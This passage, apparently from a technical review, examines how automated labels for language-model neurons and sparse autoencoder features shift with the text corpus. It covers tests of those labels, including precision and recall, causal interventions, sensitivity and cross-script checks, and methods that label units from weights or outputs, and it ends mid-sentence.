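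It is much less clear that the labels stayed similar when the corpus changed. The study measured similarity by turning each label into a vector with a small embedding model, E5-small-v2, and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It also used *BERTScore* (2019), which compares the words of two texts using vectors that depend on their context. Across corpora, the cosine averaged 0.840 for Pythia and 0.824 for Apertus, and BERTScore averaged 0.844 and 0.832.

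In practice, both scales start well above zero, so those numbers are less high than they look. According to Hugging Face's *E5-small-v2* page, the model's cosines normally fall between about 0.7 and 1.0, and only their order matters. BERTScore has the same problem. In a forum thread, *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, the unrelated sentences "who are you" and "look at the dogs" score 0.86 on one of its components. According to the software's release notes, as listed by PyUp, good and bad matches get very similar scores with the kind of model used here.

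The software can rescale BERTScore so that a baseline value becomes zero. In an example from the documentation, *bert-score 0.3.13*, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.831. The last column below shows the study's averages rescaled with that baseline, assuming the researchers used the same default settings.

| What changed | Cosine (Pythia, Apertus) | BERTScore (Pythia, Apertus) | BERTScore after rescaling |
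|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.840, 0.824 | 0.844, 0.832 | 0.08, 0.00 |
| Explainer | 0.853, 0.841 | 0.849, 0.841 | 0.11, 0.06 |
| Draw of examples | 0.892, 0.878 | 0.874, 0.864 | 0.25, 0.19 |
| Wording of the label | 0.942, 0.949 | 0.924, 0.924 | 0.55, 0.55 |

By this measure, labels for the same feature from different corpora are barely more similar than the baseline. These measures work well for ranking the rows, and changing the corpus produced the least similar labels in both models.

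Low similarity between labels doesn't prove that the meaning changed. Two explainers that read the same ten passages produced labels almost as dissimilar as those from two corpora, and some of that difference must be in style. The study doesn't report how similar the labels for different features are on the same corpus, which would be a useful comparison. If a feature's Pile and Wikipedia labels are no more alike than the labels of two unrelated features, the corpus has probably changed the meaning.

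The examples in its appendix are more informative than the averages. These are the labels for one Apertus feature, with an average cosine of 0.836:

| Corpus | Label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Headings, titles, or introductory sections | 0.677 |
| C4 | Physical properties, processes or characteristics of objects | 0.773 |
| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements, observations, or beliefs | 0.823 |
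| GitHub code | Assembly language code, including comments | 0.822 |

van der Ben and colleagues present this feature as an example of stability, because its scores stayed in a narrow range. For someone who wants to know what the feature does, it is close to the opposite. It looks like BERT's neuron 221 again, this time in an SAE feature from a current pipeline, and each of the four labels scored well on the corpus that produced it. A good score on one corpus would have given no warning.

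Some label changes are less serious. One Pythia feature was labelled as bacteria on the Pile, diseases on C4 and Wikipedia, and computer viruses on GitHub. A broader label such as "viruses and infections" would cover all four. The average cosine for this feature was 0.864, only slightly above the 0.836 for the feature with four unrelated labels, so it would be hard to choose a cut-off that separates the two cases.

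The appendix shows labels from all four corpora for four features. On GitHub, three of the four were labeled "assembly language", including features from both models. All three may respond specifically to assembly code. Or assembly files may be so unlike the rest of the corpus that they strongly activate many features, just as Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a few unusual Quora questions filled many of BERT's top tens. Four hand-picked examples are too few to tell which explanation is right. It would be easy to count how often the same passages appear among the exemplars of different features, and this would show whether the labels describe the features or the oddest files in the corpus.

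### A stability check and a reporting list

van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their scores before relying on them. The researcher repeats the whole evaluation several times, changing only one factor, and computes the ICC and the lift for the best features. An ICC below 0.5 means that the scores are unreliable, and a lift below 2 means that the choice of best features is close to random. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't show that the labels are correct.

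The threshold for lift is too low for small samples. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature have a lift of about 2.6 and pass the threshold. Reporting the number of shared features alongside the lift would be clearer.

The researchers recommend varying the random draw by default, because it takes little compute and often revealed the most instability. Someone who plans to use the labels on other kinds of text should vary the corpus as well, since repeated draws from Wikipedia won't show what a feature does in code. The two checks need a similar number of calls to a language model. For Pythia, the experiment with four corpora took 4,705 calls and the one with five draws took 5,970. To check a single label, a researcher can resample its exemplars and see whether the label stays the same.

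They also list what every paper should report:

- the corpus, including its name, size and type of text
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer model and its version
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the lift

The judge and the test passages can both change a score, but the list leaves out the judge, which the study kept fixed, and doesn't separate the test passages from the corpus. It would also help to report how many features had enough examples for a label, because this study's average scores don't show that so many of the labels came from fewer than ten passages.

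## Testing labels on inputs outside the strongest examples

Most scores come from testing a label on more text of the kind that produced it, so they seldom show what the unit does elsewhere. A more demanding test is to look for inputs that could prove the label wrong. A researcher can write sentences that fit the label and see whether the unit activates, search for text that activates the unit but doesn't fit the label, or keep a sentence's meaning and change its wording, language or script. Labels with good scores often fail these tests, sometimes because the label is wrong and sometimes because the unit responds to its concept less reliably than the label suggests.

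### Precision and recall

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues treated each of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons as a claim that the neuron activates on all inputs that fit the label and no others. A label loses precision when inputs that fit it don't activate the neuron, and loses recall when inputs that don't fit it do.

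Suppose a neuron activates on all four-digit years and nothing else. The label "numbers" has poor precision, because the neuron doesn't activate on most numbers. The label "the year 1999" has perfect precision but poor recall, because it leaves out all the other years. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, and is high only when both are high.

The researchers randomly sampled 300 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6% of OpenAI's labels. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence containing each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each token fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

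Average precision was 0.64, meaning that more than a third of the examples that fit a label didn't activate its neuron. Recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated the neuron didn't fit the label. The labels still carried some information, because F1 was 0.56 and fell to zero when the researchers paired each label with a random neuron.

These are some of the errors:

| Label | Fits the label, but the neuron stayed inactive | Activated the neuron, but doesn't fit |
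|---|---|---|
| The word "most" and words related to comparison | "the most talented artist in the group" | A sentence about people's hostility towards each other |
| Colour-related words | "magenta" | A sentence about a woman opening a bakery |
| Names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | "Stephen Hawking" | A sentence about a software engineer |

One neuron's label, "days of the week", made both kinds of error, apparently for a single reason. The neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and none of the days that failed to activate it followed "on". Mentioning the preposition in the label would probably have fixed much of the problem. The top exemplars may well have been full of phrases like "on Wednesday", in which an explainer would naturally pick out the day.

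The researchers also manually examined 100 labels with recall errors. In at least six cases, the neuron activated on the opposite of its label. One neuron labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to words such as "drastic" and "enormous". More often, the neuron activated on an unrelated but coherent concept, as we would expect from a polysemantic unit.

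The exact figures depend on the researchers' decision to count any value above zero as an activation. This raises measured precision, because even a faint response counts as a success, and lowers measured recall, because OpenAI's explainer was given only strong activations and could not describe the faint ones.

Vague wording adds further error. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it's hard to say what "mentions of pizza and related food items" excludes. Another label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron ignores question marks, readers could disagree about whether that label is wrong. The researchers removed the ambiguous sentences they noticed, and they suggest that a programming language might work better for such descriptions.

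F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so among these labels a higher score did not mean a more accurate label. But all of them scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak. Labels that score 0.9 could still be more accurate than labels that score 0.1.

### Why rare counterexamples escape the score

A label with a precision of 0.5 can easily have a perfect simulation score. The researchers give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The passages that strongly activated this neuron all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The label loses points only if "2001" appears in a random passage.

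If a share $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", one random passage lacks it with probability $1-p$, and five independent passages all lack it with probability $(1-p)^5$. The chance of finding at least one counterexample is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is small. For $p$ = 0.1%, the chance of finding a counterexample is about 0.5%, so the faulty label would keep its perfect score about 199 times in 200. The last column of this table gives the number of random passages needed to raise that chance to 95%.

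| Share of passages with a counterexample | Chance that five passages include one | Passages needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 4.9% | about 300 |
| 5% | 23% | about 60 |

The share also depends on the corpus. "2001" might appear in 5% of the passages in an archive of news from that year and in almost none in a collection of Victorian novels. The same label for the same neuron would then lose points fairly often on the news and almost never on the novels. This may be one reason scores for the same feature vary so much between small samples.

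Writing test sentences from the label avoids the problem, because about half of the sentences will mention "2001" however rare it is in the corpus. But precision on these sentences doesn't measure how often the label is right on ordinary text. Someone using the label to sort web pages would rarely meet the counterexample, but they would be wrong every time if they used it to work out how the model represents the year 2001.

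Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, reach a similar conclusion by testing the scores themselves. They take the correct description of a unit and make it too narrow, by randomly removing half of the inputs it covers, or too general, by adding inputs that don't belong. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they tested passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation, but correlation failed when the passages mixed strongly activating and random ones. OpenAI's score therefore seems to be weak because of its choice of passages, not because it uses a correlation.

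### Swapping activations to test what a neuron does

Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only the text that activates a neuron. The model may make little use of that neuron when it processes the labeled concept. Jing Huang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they changed activations and watched the model's output.

The method is called an interchange intervention. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model outputs 2024. The researcher runs a second prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and records the neuron's activation, then reruns the first prompt with that activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now output 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes to the expected answer.

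The researchers mostly tested groups of neurons, because a model may spread a concept over many of them. They chose six common concepts that cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, including numbers, verbs and locations. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, with 256 prompt pairs per task. They selected the neurons to swap in three ways:

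- by how well their labels matched the concept, according to OpenAI's scores
- by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test prompts
- at random

Neurons selected by activation had by far the largest effect on the output. On most tasks, neurons selected by label had about as much effect as random ones, so the labels were usually no help in choosing which neurons to edit. Labels about numbers did better than random selection, but still much worse than selection by activation.

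Selection by activation had an advantage because it used the test prompts. The comparison between labels and random selection doesn't have this problem, and its result is more worrying. That result may still be due more to the use of single neurons as the unit than to the labels. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output as expected, so even a perfect label for one neuron might have failed. The groups of neurons were also broad. One neuron with a label about numbers might detect digits in the prompt while another helps to compare two quantities, and a given task may need only one of them.

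A related test trained classifiers to predict a label's concept from one or more neurons. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60 for the neuron that had been given the label and 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons, F1 was 0.73 for those with the most similar labels and 0.69 for random ones. Information about a concept seems to be spread so widely through a layer that choosing neurons by label adds very little once a classifier can combine enough of them.

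Later researchers have developed other causal tests, which the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) describes as the most rigorous kind. In intervention scoring, they artificially activate a feature and check whether the model's output shifts in the way the label predicts. In surprisal scoring, they measure whether giving the model the label lowers its prediction error on relevant text. A label can describe a feature's inputs correctly and still fail a test of its outputs. For example, a feature labeled "bread" might activate on that word but mainly raise the probability of "butter".

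### Features that miss text like their own examples

Low precision can mean that the label is broader than the feature's real subject, or that the label is right but the feature misses some of the text it should respond to. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these cases by leaving the label out of the test.

Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens of text and kept 15 passages for each SAE feature: the ten that activated it most strongly and five others sampled with a preference for higher activations. GPT-4.1-mini read these and wrote ten new passages with the properties they shared. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. When Tian and colleagues added an automated label to the instructions in early trials, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. They think some of the labels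 were too general, which would mean the labels had lost information that was clear from the passages.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (under 2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, though Tian and colleagues describe this as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. With ten independent passages, a feature that activates on 70% of similar text would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, but would almost never score 0.2 or less.

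A blinded check suggests that the low values are real. Human annotators compared new passages with a feature's exemplars and rated their similarity. They judged 79% of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature to be "indistinguishable" from the exemplars, compared with 83% of 24 passages that had activated it. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated. GPT-4.1-mini was therefore mostly writing the right kind of text, and the features were failing to activate on it.

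The 6% figure covers only features that are common and still activate on short passages. Tian and colleagues left out any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens. They then cut the passages down to the ten tokens on either side of the activation, and kept only features that still activated on at least 90% of the shortened passages. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 passed both filters. Rare features, and those that need a long context, might be more or less reliable than those that passed.

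Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*. An SAE may have a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, and because training rewards using few features at once, the mathematics feature may stay inactive whenever the algebra feature activates. Its label would still be "mathematics", and it would be hard to tell from its exemplars that algebra was missing.

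Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used paraphrases to study the problem. They tested SAEs for GPT-2 that keep only the $k$ strongest features for each vector. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rarer features fell from 0.645 to 0.497. SAE size mattered much less, and the averages for the three sizes tested were within two percentage points of one another. A feature just above the cut-off can drop out when a small change in wording raises another feature above it, and a larger $k$ puts more features close to the cut-off.

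This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who found that size mattered and that SAEs with more active features had slightly higher sensitivity. The two teams measured different things. The "rare" features in the GPT-2 study activate on 0.5% to 5% of vectors, whereas a typical feature in the million-feature SAE activates on about 0.01%. The models, SAE designs and test texts also differed, so it's unclear which finding applies to the features people usually look up. A low score after paraphrasing isn't always a fault, since some features respond to a particular wording and should stop activating when it changes.

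A sensitivity test can't show that a label is incomplete, because the new passages imitate the exemplars and so keep to the subjects of the corpus the exemplars came from. For the invented unit that responds to resting dough and to people waiting, a test based on the Q&A site would produce more questions about dough. The unit would activate on them and score high on sensitivity, but the test would miss its response to people waiting. A researcher would have to repeat the test with exemplars from the novels to find that pattern.

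### The same sentence in two scripts

People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without losing information. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change a sentence's script while keeping its language, wording and meaning the same.

The test used 300 sentences from FLORES+, a translation benchmark that includes news, educational and travel writing. Each sentence had versions in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. Karne ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. Neuronpedia supplied labels written by two explainer models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite.

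To enter the test on a given sentence, a feature had to activate on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. These differ in script, language and wording, so a feature that activates on both probably responds to something in the meaning. A language model also had to classify its label as a description of content, not of spelling, grammar or language. Karne then counted how often the feature failed to activate on other versions of the sentence. These are the miss rates with Claude Sonnet's labels:

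| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian, averaged over its two scripts, about four times as often as English. At layer 16, the ratio was about 1.4. One feature labeled "mice" activated on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian, a limitation that can't be seen from its label. Gemini's labels produced nearly the same ratios between scripts, and the smaller Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-1B also missed Serbian more often than English. In the last layer tested in Gemma-3-1B, the miss rates were 54% for Serbian and 6% for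 English.

The comparison between languages favours English and Russian because Karne selected features that activate on those languages. The English paraphrase and the Russian original are rewordings of the selected texts, so the selection partly explains their low miss rates. Karne says the absolute gaps between languages are therefore upper bounds. The selection didn't use either Serbian script, so the ratio between their miss rates doesn't have this bias.

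Reading only the last token, which is usually the full stop, may matter more. A feature for mice could activate on the word for mice in every version and still count as a miss if it was inactive on the last token. Neuronpedia's labels describe the tokens on which a feature activates most strongly, which can be anywhere in a passage. Karne also tried averaging over all tokens and taking the maximum, but in a comparison of whole sets of features, only the last token clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones. The two Serbian versions have the same words in the same order, so this problem is also less serious for the comparison between scripts.

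Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the concept it named in only 58%. In the other 42%, the sentence didn't contain the concept, so someone who believed the label would have expected the feature to stay inactive in all four versions, but it had activated on the English and Russian ones. Those cases show that the label has poor recall in English and Russian, not that an accurate label stops working in Serbian.

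Karne was the only annotator and could see which script had failed, so the 58% is a rough estimate. Nobody did a similar check of the sentences on which the features did activate in Serbian, so we can't calculate a corrected miss rate.

The labels play a small part in the main result. Karne used them only to choose which features to test, and the ratios between scripts were similar without that filter. The miss rates measure whether features respond consistently to different versions of a sentence, which is close to what Tian and colleagues call sensitivity. The result still matters to someone who relies on a label, because a search using a feature named "mice" would find fewer of the relevant sentences in Cyrillic.

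Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of language that the model saw most often in training. Estimates of web text fit this explanation. English is the main language of 40–45% of pages in a large public web crawl, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of under 0.3%, and about 70% of Serbian online seems to be in Latin script. But Karne didn't have the model's training data. The SAE may also be part of the cause, since a more general feature might activate in place of the one that stopped activating, and Karne didn't look for replacements. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, so we can't tell from these results how features behave in languages like Thai or Swahili.

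### Too broad, too narrow or tied to one form of text

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example of labels that are too broad or too narrow. A unit in a vision model activates on pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The F1 column is calculated from the other two columns.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
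| Cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Testing a label takes both precision and recall, because "dog" and "pet" have the same precision, while "animal" and "pet" have the same recall. Without the bear, monkey and flamingo in the test set, "animal" would look perfect by every measure. In the same way, an overly broad label will go unnoticed if the corpus has no examples that fit the label but don't activate the unit.

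*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature that Neuronpedia labels as related to web development instructions. Text written to fit this label didn't activate the feature at all. Text written to fit a new label, which named the Dart programming language and some of its packages, activated it strongly. The paper promotes its own labelling method, so this example may be unusually clear. Programming instructions were probably the most obvious thing the exemplars had in common, which would explain the mistake in the original label.

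*SAGE* (2025) turns this test into a score called generative accuracy. A language model writes sentences from the label alone, and a sentence counts as a success if it activates the feature at more than half the highest activation among the top ten exemplars. The threshold therefore depends on the corpus. If a corpus contains a single extreme example, the threshold rises and the same sentences are less likely to pass.

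Low generative accuracy may mean that the label is too broad or that the feature is unreliable. Tian and colleagues' test can help distinguish the two. If sentences based on the label fail to activate the feature but sentences that imitate the exemplars succeed, the label has probably left out a detail and needs to be narrower. If both fail, a better label may not help much, and reporting the feature's sensitivity next to its label would be more useful.

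A researcher can find that a label is too narrow only by starting from the unit's activations, preferably in several corpora. "Song titles" is too narrow for BERT's neuron 221, but testing sentences about songs would not show this, however many were used. A wider label works when the missing cases belong to the same concept, as "pet" includes both dogs and cats. But a unit that activates on song titles, historical dates and people taking things out of containers needs several labels. A single label general enough to cover all three would gain recall but lose precision, because it would also cover a great deal of text that doesn't activate the unit.

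A label that holds only in one form of text can have perfect precision and recall there. If a feature activates on every mention of mice in English and on nothing else, the label "mice" will pass every test in English. To find the fault, the researcher has to keep the meaning the same and change the language or script, or perhaps rewrite a formal statement as a chat message. The researcher can then correct the label by adding where it has been checked, as in "mice, tested in English and Russian".

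Test sentences written by a language model have a distinctive style. GPT-3.5's examples for the GPT-2 XL neurons are short, grammatical statements such as "Financial planning is paramount for a secure future." A unit that responds to a concept in sentences like that might not respond to it in source code, legal contracts or a hurried text message. Someone who plans to use a label on chat logs should therefore write at least some of the test sentences in that style.

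## Ways to make a label depend less on the corpus

Testing can show that a label fits only one kind of text, but it doesn't supply a better label. Several methods are meant to produce labels that depend less on the corpus. Some still use passages, but with more careful selection or with several labels for each unit. Others start from the model's weights or from the unit's effect on the model's output. Resampling measures how easily another sample of text would have changed the label, but it doesn't change the label itself.

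### Choosing the passages more carefully

The simplest change is to search several corpora separately and keep the strongest passages from each. With corpora $D_1$ to $D_m$, the exemplars become

$$E = E_k(D_1) \cup E_k(D_2) \cup \dots \cup E_k(D_m)$$

The explainer can be given the top $k$ sentences from each corpus, rather than the top sentences from all the corpora pooled together. For BERT's neuron 221, the top ten sentences from each of Quora, Wikipedia and the novels would show the explainer all three of the neuron's patterns.

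An explainer given all thirty sentences at once may write a label too vague to be useful. It's safer to write one label per corpus and compare the labels, as van der Ben and colleagues did in their study of scores. This takes one search and one explainer call per corpus, and it still misses any trigger that appears in none of the corpora.

A researcher can also draw passages from the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues found that this can make the label too broad. Weak activations may come from a second meaning or from noise, and the explainer can't easily distinguish the two.

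Showing the explainer passages that don't activate the unit should help narrow a broad label. Random passages won't help much, because almost any label for a unit that responds to bread already excludes court reports. Near misses are more useful, and one way to find them is to search for text that resembles the exemplars but doesn't activate the unit. If a unit responds only to bread, a few passages about soup and rice would steer the explainer away from "food". The closest evidence is that OpenAI's scores rose after GPT-4 used counterexamples to revise finished labels. It's unclear how much contrasting passages would help an explainer that had them from the start. These passages also come from a corpus, so the label would still depend on whether that corpus contains text about foods other than bread.

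### Several labels for one unit

If the corpora show unrelated patterns, no single label will fit them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that writes five labels for every unit. The method runs 512-token passages from the web corpus C4 through the model and ranks them by the unit's average activation. It then takes 1,000 passages evenly spaced through the top 1% of the ranking. A second model turns each passage into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest passages in each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a label for the group.

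The even steps can reveal a weaker trigger that an ordinary top-20 list would miss. The invented unit from earlier has a strong trigger A, which occurs once per million tokens, and a weaker trigger B, which occurs once per ten thousand. In a large corpus, A would fill the top-20 list. But A appears in only about one 512-token passage in 2,000, or 0.05% of them, so only about 50 of the 1,000 passages PRISM draws from the top 1% would contain it. The rest would contain B, so the clusters could show both. PRISM would still miss a third trigger weaker than B, because B is common enough to fill the rest of the top 1%.

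To test a label, a language model writes text that fits the label. The score is the probability that this text activates the unit more strongly than control text does, so a score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 (OpenAI) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) |
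| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) |

The first column favors PRISM because it counts the best of five labels, while the earlier methods get only one. When the researchers gave the GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single correct label. The averages are a fairer comparison, and on those PRISM only ties with OpenAI and scores below the other method. But PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 is well above 0.65, so at least one of the five labels usually does describe something that activates a GPT-2 XL neuron. For SAE features, there's little evidence that PRISM helps.

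PRISM always finds five clusters, however many meanings the unit has. If their labels are similar, it treats the unit as having one meaning. This may not always work, because the clusters depend on the subject of the whole passage. A unit that responds to one preposition could get five labels about five subjects. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* lists dependence on the corpus as a limitation, since a pattern that is rare or absent in C4 can't produce a cluster.

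NeuronScope, from Liu and colleagues, takes its exemplars from both web text and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o first writes a deliberately inclusive description and splits it into single conditions, such as "activates on the # symbol in code comments". An algorithm then groups similar conditions, so the number of labels can vary between neurons. GPT-4o rewrites each group's label for up to five rounds. In each round it proposes eight candidates, and a simulator scores them against the neuron's real activations on held-out text.

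Rewriting NeuronScope's labels raised their average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested in three models. In layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average rose from 0.539 to 0.620. This compares the labels only with their own earlier versions, so it doesn't show that several labels are better than one. If the final scores come from the same held-out text that guided the rewriting, choosing the best of 40 candidates would also raise them a little. The tests covered only the 200 neurons per layer that activated most often.

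NeuronScope compares its method with an outside one using only examples, and one of them shows a weakness. An earlier pipeline had labelled a Llama neuron as names of particular US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often next to a university. NeuronScope gave it three labels: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world in any language or script. Because these are nested versions of one idea, counting them as separate concepts would exaggerate how polysemantic the neuron is. The third label is also so broad that it probably has poor precision.

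Using both chat and web text is a sensible precaution for anyone who will apply the labels to a chatbot. How much it helps depends on whether some exemplars are reserved for each source. Code comments, contracts and other rarer kinds of text may still be missing.

### Inputs built for the unit

A more radical option is to build an input for the unit instead of searching for text. Baeumel and colleagues did this for BERT's neurons and called it feature textualization. The input is a vector rather than text, so the researcher tries to interpret it by finding the closest words in BERT's vocabulary.

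For single neurons, the words closest to the optimised inputs did not help with labelling. For one first-layer neuron, they were "triple", "slightest" and "serie". The cosine similarity between an optimised input and its closest word averaged 0.12, where 1 means the same direction. That is lower than the similarity of 0.15 between two unrelated words, "sofa" and "unit", in the same space.

The method worked better on groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the researchers selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word, and built one input for the whole group. With 10 neurons per group, the original word was never the closest to that input. It was closest in 48% of cases with 100 neurons and 67% with 250. The input for the "crowd" group was closest to "crowd", "crowds", "audience" and "audiences". The researchers acknowledge that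 the test is partly circular, because they selected each group using the same word they then tried to recover. But it does show that the method can recover a word when enough neurons respond to it.

Feature textualization depends on no corpus, but it rarely produces a label for a single unit, and optimising an input separately for every neuron is too slow for a large model. The researchers suggest that the optimised inputs may be like adversarial examples, which exploit quirks of a network and mean nothing to people. They propose a constraint that would pull the inputs towards real words. This might make them readable, but it would also bring back an assumption about what normal text looks like, which the method was meant to avoid.

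### Labels from the unit's effect on the output

When a unit is active, it adds a fixed vector $v$ to the model's running vector, and this changes which tokens the model is likely to produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use this effect to write labels in two ways.

*Vocabulary projection* uses only the weights. A language model ends by multiplying its final vector by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Applying the same step to the unit's vector gives

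$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before that step. The 50 highest entries of $w$ are the tokens the unit promotes most, and the 50 lowest are the ones it suppresses most. GPT-4o mini reads both lists and writes the label. The whole calculation is one matrix multiplication.

*Token change* measures a unit's effect on the output logits while the model is running. The researchers gave the model 32 random prompts of 32 tokens from the Pile, ran it once normally and once with the unit fixed at a high activation, and averaged the change in each token's logit. The explainer received the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. Unlike projection, this method includes whatever later layers do with the unit's vector.

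A label based on the words a feature promotes in the model's output can differ from one based on its exemplars, even when both are right. One feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest something neither would alone, that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers tested each label against both the unit's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that fit the label and five that didn't, and the label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For the output test, the model being studied wrote one set of texts with the unit amplified and one set with each of two random units amplified. A judge then had to choose the set that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

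Exemplar labels did better than either output method on the input test, and the output methods did better on the output test. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining the evidence worked best overall. For Gemma 2, labels that drew on all three methods beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. The main exception was the input test for Llama neurons, where a pipeline from the research lab Transluce came first. It writes several labels from exemplars and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

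An irrelevant label could pass the input test about half the time, because a neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than their pass rates. On some Gemma 2 features, a label from the two output methods combined scored within 3.5 points of the exemplar label, a good result for methods that use hardly any text.

Output-based labels can also help find activating inputs that a corpus lacks. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that Neuronpedia classed as dead because no text there had activated them. They built 1,600 prompts for each feature from its promoted and suppressed tokens and its output-based labels. At least one prompt activated 576 of the features (31%), which shows that many "dead" features can be activated with the right text. However, most of these (423) responded to a single token after the marker that opens the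 text. That is an unusual input, and features that respond to it may still be inactive on ordinary prose. It would also help to know how many features 1,600 random prompts would have activated.

Vocabulary projection uses no reference corpus, so its labels can't change with one. But it can describe a unit only through tokens, so it works poorly for a feature that tracks position in a sentence, and it works less well in early layers. Token change depends slightly on the 1,024 tokens of its prompts. The combined labels did best, but they also use exemplars, so they depend on the corpus.

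### Splitting a neuron's weights

For a polysemantic neuron, vocabulary projection returns one list that mixes several subjects. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate these subjects before the neuron is labeled. Their method, ROTATE, starts from the neuron's weights and runs no text through the model.

It relies on a statistic called kurtosis. If $z_i$ is the neuron's logit for token $i$, $V$ is the number of tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits, then

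$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few tokens have extreme logits and the rest have logits near zero. A neuron that represents one concept should have high kurtosis. The researchers checked this on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B.

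Given a neuron's weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a reflected copy $v$ that minimises

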